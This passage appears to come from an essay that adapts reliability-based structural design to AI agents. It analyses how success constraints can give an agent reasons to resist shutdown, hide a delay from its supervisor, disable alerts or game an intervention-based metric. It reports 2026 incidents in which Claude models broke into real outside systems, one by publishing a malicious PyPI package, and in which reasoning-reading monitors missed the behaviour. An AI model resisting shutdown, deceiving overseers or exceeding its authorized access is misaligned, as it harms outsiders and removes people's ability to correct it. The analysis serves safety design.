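In the earlier example, an agent has to get a replacement part delivered by Friday. If success means only that the part arrives on time, the definition doesn't cover whether the part fits, how much the agent may spend or what it may do to other customers. The calculated probability of success then doesn't account for those requirements, just as a structure's calculated probability of failure excludes any failure mode that wasn't listed.

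*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that AI developers have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, but that most organizations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

The next step is to estimate the probability of success. A long task resembles a chain of bars because one failed step can ruin the result. If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 36% of the time. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

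Delivery records can help with an ordinary order, but there may be no records for an unusual plan. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out a similar problem in classification, where models usually treat cases far from the boundary between two categories as clear, even though this distance means little where there are no training data. An agent's estimates may likewise be worst for its most unusual plans. Searching through many plans makes this more serious because the search favours plans whose chance of success the agent overestimates, as happens with structural designs.

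Someone then has to choose p. Suppose plan A, which orders from one reliable supplier, costs 10 units and has an estimated success probability of 0.990. Plan B adds an order from a second supplier, which raises the cost to 14 and the estimated probability to 0.999. The extra 4 units raise the probability by 0.009, so plan B is worthwhile only if a missed delivery costs more than about 440 units, or 44 times the price of plan A. A missed delivery might cost that much if the part is for a hospital generator, but not if it is for an office chair. Many tasks therefore justify a much lower p than a building does.

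### When being switched off counts as failure

Now suppose there is a 2% chance that someone switches the agent off before it finishes, whichever plan it follows, and that the estimates leave this out. Each plan's true probability of success is then 98% of its estimated one.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 10 | 14 |
| Estimated success, without shutdown | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| True success, with shutdown | 0.970 | 0.979 |
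| Reaches 0.99 if the estimate omits shutdown | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches 0.99 if shutdown counts as failure | No | No |
| Reaches 0.95 if shutdown counts as failure | Yes | Yes |

With p = 0.99 and the incomplete estimate, the agent chooses plan A and fails about 3% of the time, three times as often as permitted. But it has no reason to interfere with the off switch, because its calculation doesn't include shutdown.

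If the developers correct the estimate and count shutdown as failure, neither plan passes, because the 2% chance of shutdown limits even a perfect plan to a 98% success rate. The steel bar had the same problem when a truck could knock down its frame, but unlike the bar, an agent may be able to interfere with the cause of failure, which here is its off switch. If it can reduce the chance of shutdown from 2% to 0.9%, plan B passes. Adding a missing failure mode usually leads engineers to a safer design, but here it gives the agent a reason to resist control.

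With p = 0.95, plan A meets the constraint even when the chance of shutdown is counted, and interfering with the switch would only add to the plan's cost. This is an advantage over an agent that maximizes its chance of success, which would benefit from preventing shutdown even when already very likely to succeed.

However, the advantage disappears if the chance of shutdown rises above about 5%, because neither plan then reaches 0.95 and the agent again has a reason to interfere. It can also have a reason to interfere even when an acceptable plan exists. With p = 0.975, plan B meets the constraint without interference at a cost of 14. If the agent can halve the chance of shutdown at a cost of 1, perhaps by hiding a delay from its supervisor, plan A reaches 0.980 at a total cost of 11. The agent would then hide the delay because that is cheaper than placing a second order.

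Plan A's margin at p = 0.95 is not secure either. It exists only because the agent has so few plans to choose from, much as the 28-millimetre bar had a margin because the supplier sold only whole sizes. An agent allowed to choose at random could carry out plan A 97.9% of the time and do nothing the rest of the time. It would then succeed with probability exactly 0.95, at an average cost of about 9.8.

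### Counting only uninterrupted runs

One possible remedy is to measure success only among runs in which nobody intervenes:

P(success | plan, no intervention) ≥ p

Plan A then has a success probability of 0.990 no matter how likely a shutdown is. It meets the constraint at p = 0.99, and the agent gains nothing by protecting itself from the off switch.

But an agent could satisfy this rule by causing interventions. Suppose plan C costs 6 and succeeds only 90% of the time. In another 9.5% of runs, the plan goes wrong so visibly that someone stops it, and in the remaining 0.5% it fails unnoticed. Among uninterrupted runs, its success rate is 0.90 / 0.905, or about 99.4%. The agent would prefer plan C to plan A, even though it leaves people to deal with many more failures.

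Some interventions of this kind are desirable. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of a model that fails safely by declining to make an uncertain prediction and passing the case to a person. An agent that asks for help when a plan goes wrong is usually better than one that carries on. But the rule has no penalty for asking, so developers would need to add one for the time people spend helping or limit how often the agent may need help.

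Alternatively, the agent could estimate how often a plan would succeed if nobody intervened. The 9.5% of runs that people stopped had already gone wrong, so they would count as failures and plan C would score only 0.90. This closes the loophole, but it requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the intervention.

Both versions make the agent indifferent to shutdown, but it may not keep the off switch working. If disabling the alerts that supervisors rely on improves plan A's score on the agent's objective, the agent will disable them. Developers could set a separate limit on the probability of this, since Dima and colleagues' method allows such a limit for any undesired event. They would still have to define interference to cover blocked alerts, misleading reports and other ways of making intervention less likely.

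If no plan meets all the limits, the agent should stop and report the problem. A structural engineer in the same position can report that no acceptable bar exists and ask the client to change the requirement.

### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

A recent case shows the harm an omitted condition can do. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems during tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and revised the explanation.

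In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. If the test had been isolated, the model could not have harmed outsiders, so a limit on such harm may have seemed unnecessary.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security vendor's database.

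Stating the missing condition would probably have helped in one of the other cases. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and clearer evidence against this did not meaningfully change its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further analysis concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks.

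These models were not success-constrained agents, so the incidents don't test that design directly. But a success constraint that defined success only as retrieving the secret would have had the same gap. The attacks on real systems would have counted as steps towards success, and the damage would not have counted as failure.

Minimizing effort might not have helped either. The runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a least-effort rule shortens a task only if there is an acceptable plan that takes less effort. If the systems the agent is permitted to use contain no solution, it needs a separate limit on effort and a way to give up. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

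### Where agents differ from structures

The most important difference from structural design is that an agent's extra effort to succeed can itself be dangerous. Making a steel bar thicker costs money but rarely hurts anyone. An agent that needs a higher chance of success may place another order, which is merely wasteful, or it may break into the courier's computer to move its package up the queue.

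A building's target reliability limits the chance of collapse, the harm engineers want to prevent, while an agent's success constraint limits the chance of an incomplete task, which may be a minor inconvenience. The closer counterpart to a structural target is therefore a limit on the chance that the agent causes serious harm. Dima and colleagues' version, with separate limits for desired and undesired events, can express both requirements. RBDO can't be copied directly because strengthening a bar makes it more useful and safer, while raising an agent's chance of success can make it less safe.

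An agent may also estimate its own chance of success, whereas other people usually check an engineer's calculations. This matters even if the agent isn't deceptive, because any overestimate can make a plan that uses fewer resources acceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar incentive for companies. If a company may release a model only when its estimated risk is below a threshold, the company benefits from a low estimate, and uncertainty about the risk makes one easier to produce. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or giving separate assessors different parts of the estimate.

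Outside checks of AI developers have begun, but they can be limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic could veto publication, although the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to transcripts and employees for the separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents.

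Another difference is that people respond to what an agent does, whereas the weight of snow on a roof doesn't depend on the roof's strength. Suppose plan B's second order looks suspicious to a supervisor and raises the chance of shutdown from 2% to 4%. Plan B's true probability of success then falls from 0.979 to about 0.959, below plan A's 0.970, even though the agent spends more on it. Structures occasionally have this problem too, as when the motion of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge increased the force of the wind on it. The problem is normal for agents, since suppliers, competitors and other agents may all respond to a plan.

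Design codes also draw on large numbers of similar structures and decades of experience. Developers can collect results much faster, and they can check an agent's estimates more easily than engineers can test a target failure probability of 7 in 100,000. If an agent estimates a 95% chance of success for each of 1,000 independent tasks, about 50 should fail, and 70 failures would be good evidence that it is overconfident.

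Rare harms are much harder to measure, even with this many tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks with no serious harm. The developer may replace the model before then, and the results might not apply to its successor. For example, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

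A low average can also hide a high risk under particular conditions. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. They involved six runs, or about 4 in 100,000, which is lower than the steel bar's failure probability. But that average is little reassurance about a test with the same misconfiguration, given the 80% rate in the simulation.

A success constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid harms that the cost measure leaves out. If the measure includes only money and time, taking a part that another customer urgently needs doesn't raise the measured cost. RBDO also leaves out harms that aren't in its formula, such as the carbon emissions of steel when it minimizes price. But the designer of a steel bar sets only a few dimensions, and most of the consequences are familiar. An agent can choose among very different kinds of action, so it has many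 more ways to harm other people without raising the measured cost.

Adding more side effects to the cost measure helps, but developers will miss some. Dima and colleagues' random choice reduces the damage from small errors in the measure. Suppose the measure assigns a cost of 9 to a harmful plan and 10 to a harmless one. A strict minimizer always chooses the harmful plan, while an agent using their formula with k = 1 chooses it about 73% of the time. If there are 20 harmless plans with a measured cost of 10, that falls to about 12%, which is still far too high if the harm is serious.

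### Margins for an agent

Extra effort by an agent can be dangerous, so developers can't simply copy the margins that structural engineers use. The table gives rough counterparts for an agent and the main weakness of each.

| Structural margin | Counterpart for an agent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety factor | A required estimate of success above what the task needs | Can lead to more intrusive plans |
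| Redundancy | A second agent or method that can take over | Copies of one model can share the same error |
| Independent checking | A person or separate system that reviews plans before the agent acts | The reviewer may accept the agent's mistaken assumptions |
| Inspection in use | Monitoring, with the power to stop the agent | The agent may have a reason to avoid it if stopping counts as failure |
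| Load testing | Trials in an isolated environment | Trials can omit important conditions, and the isolation can fail |

A check that relies on the agent's own account can fail. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they misclassified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. A reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's reasoning, such as network records for a cybersecurity test or the supplier's confirmation for an order.

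The same incidents show why one margin is not enough. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four, but isolation would have contained the models without correcting their behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Tests that did might have revealed the behaviour before a misconfiguration exposed other organizations to it.
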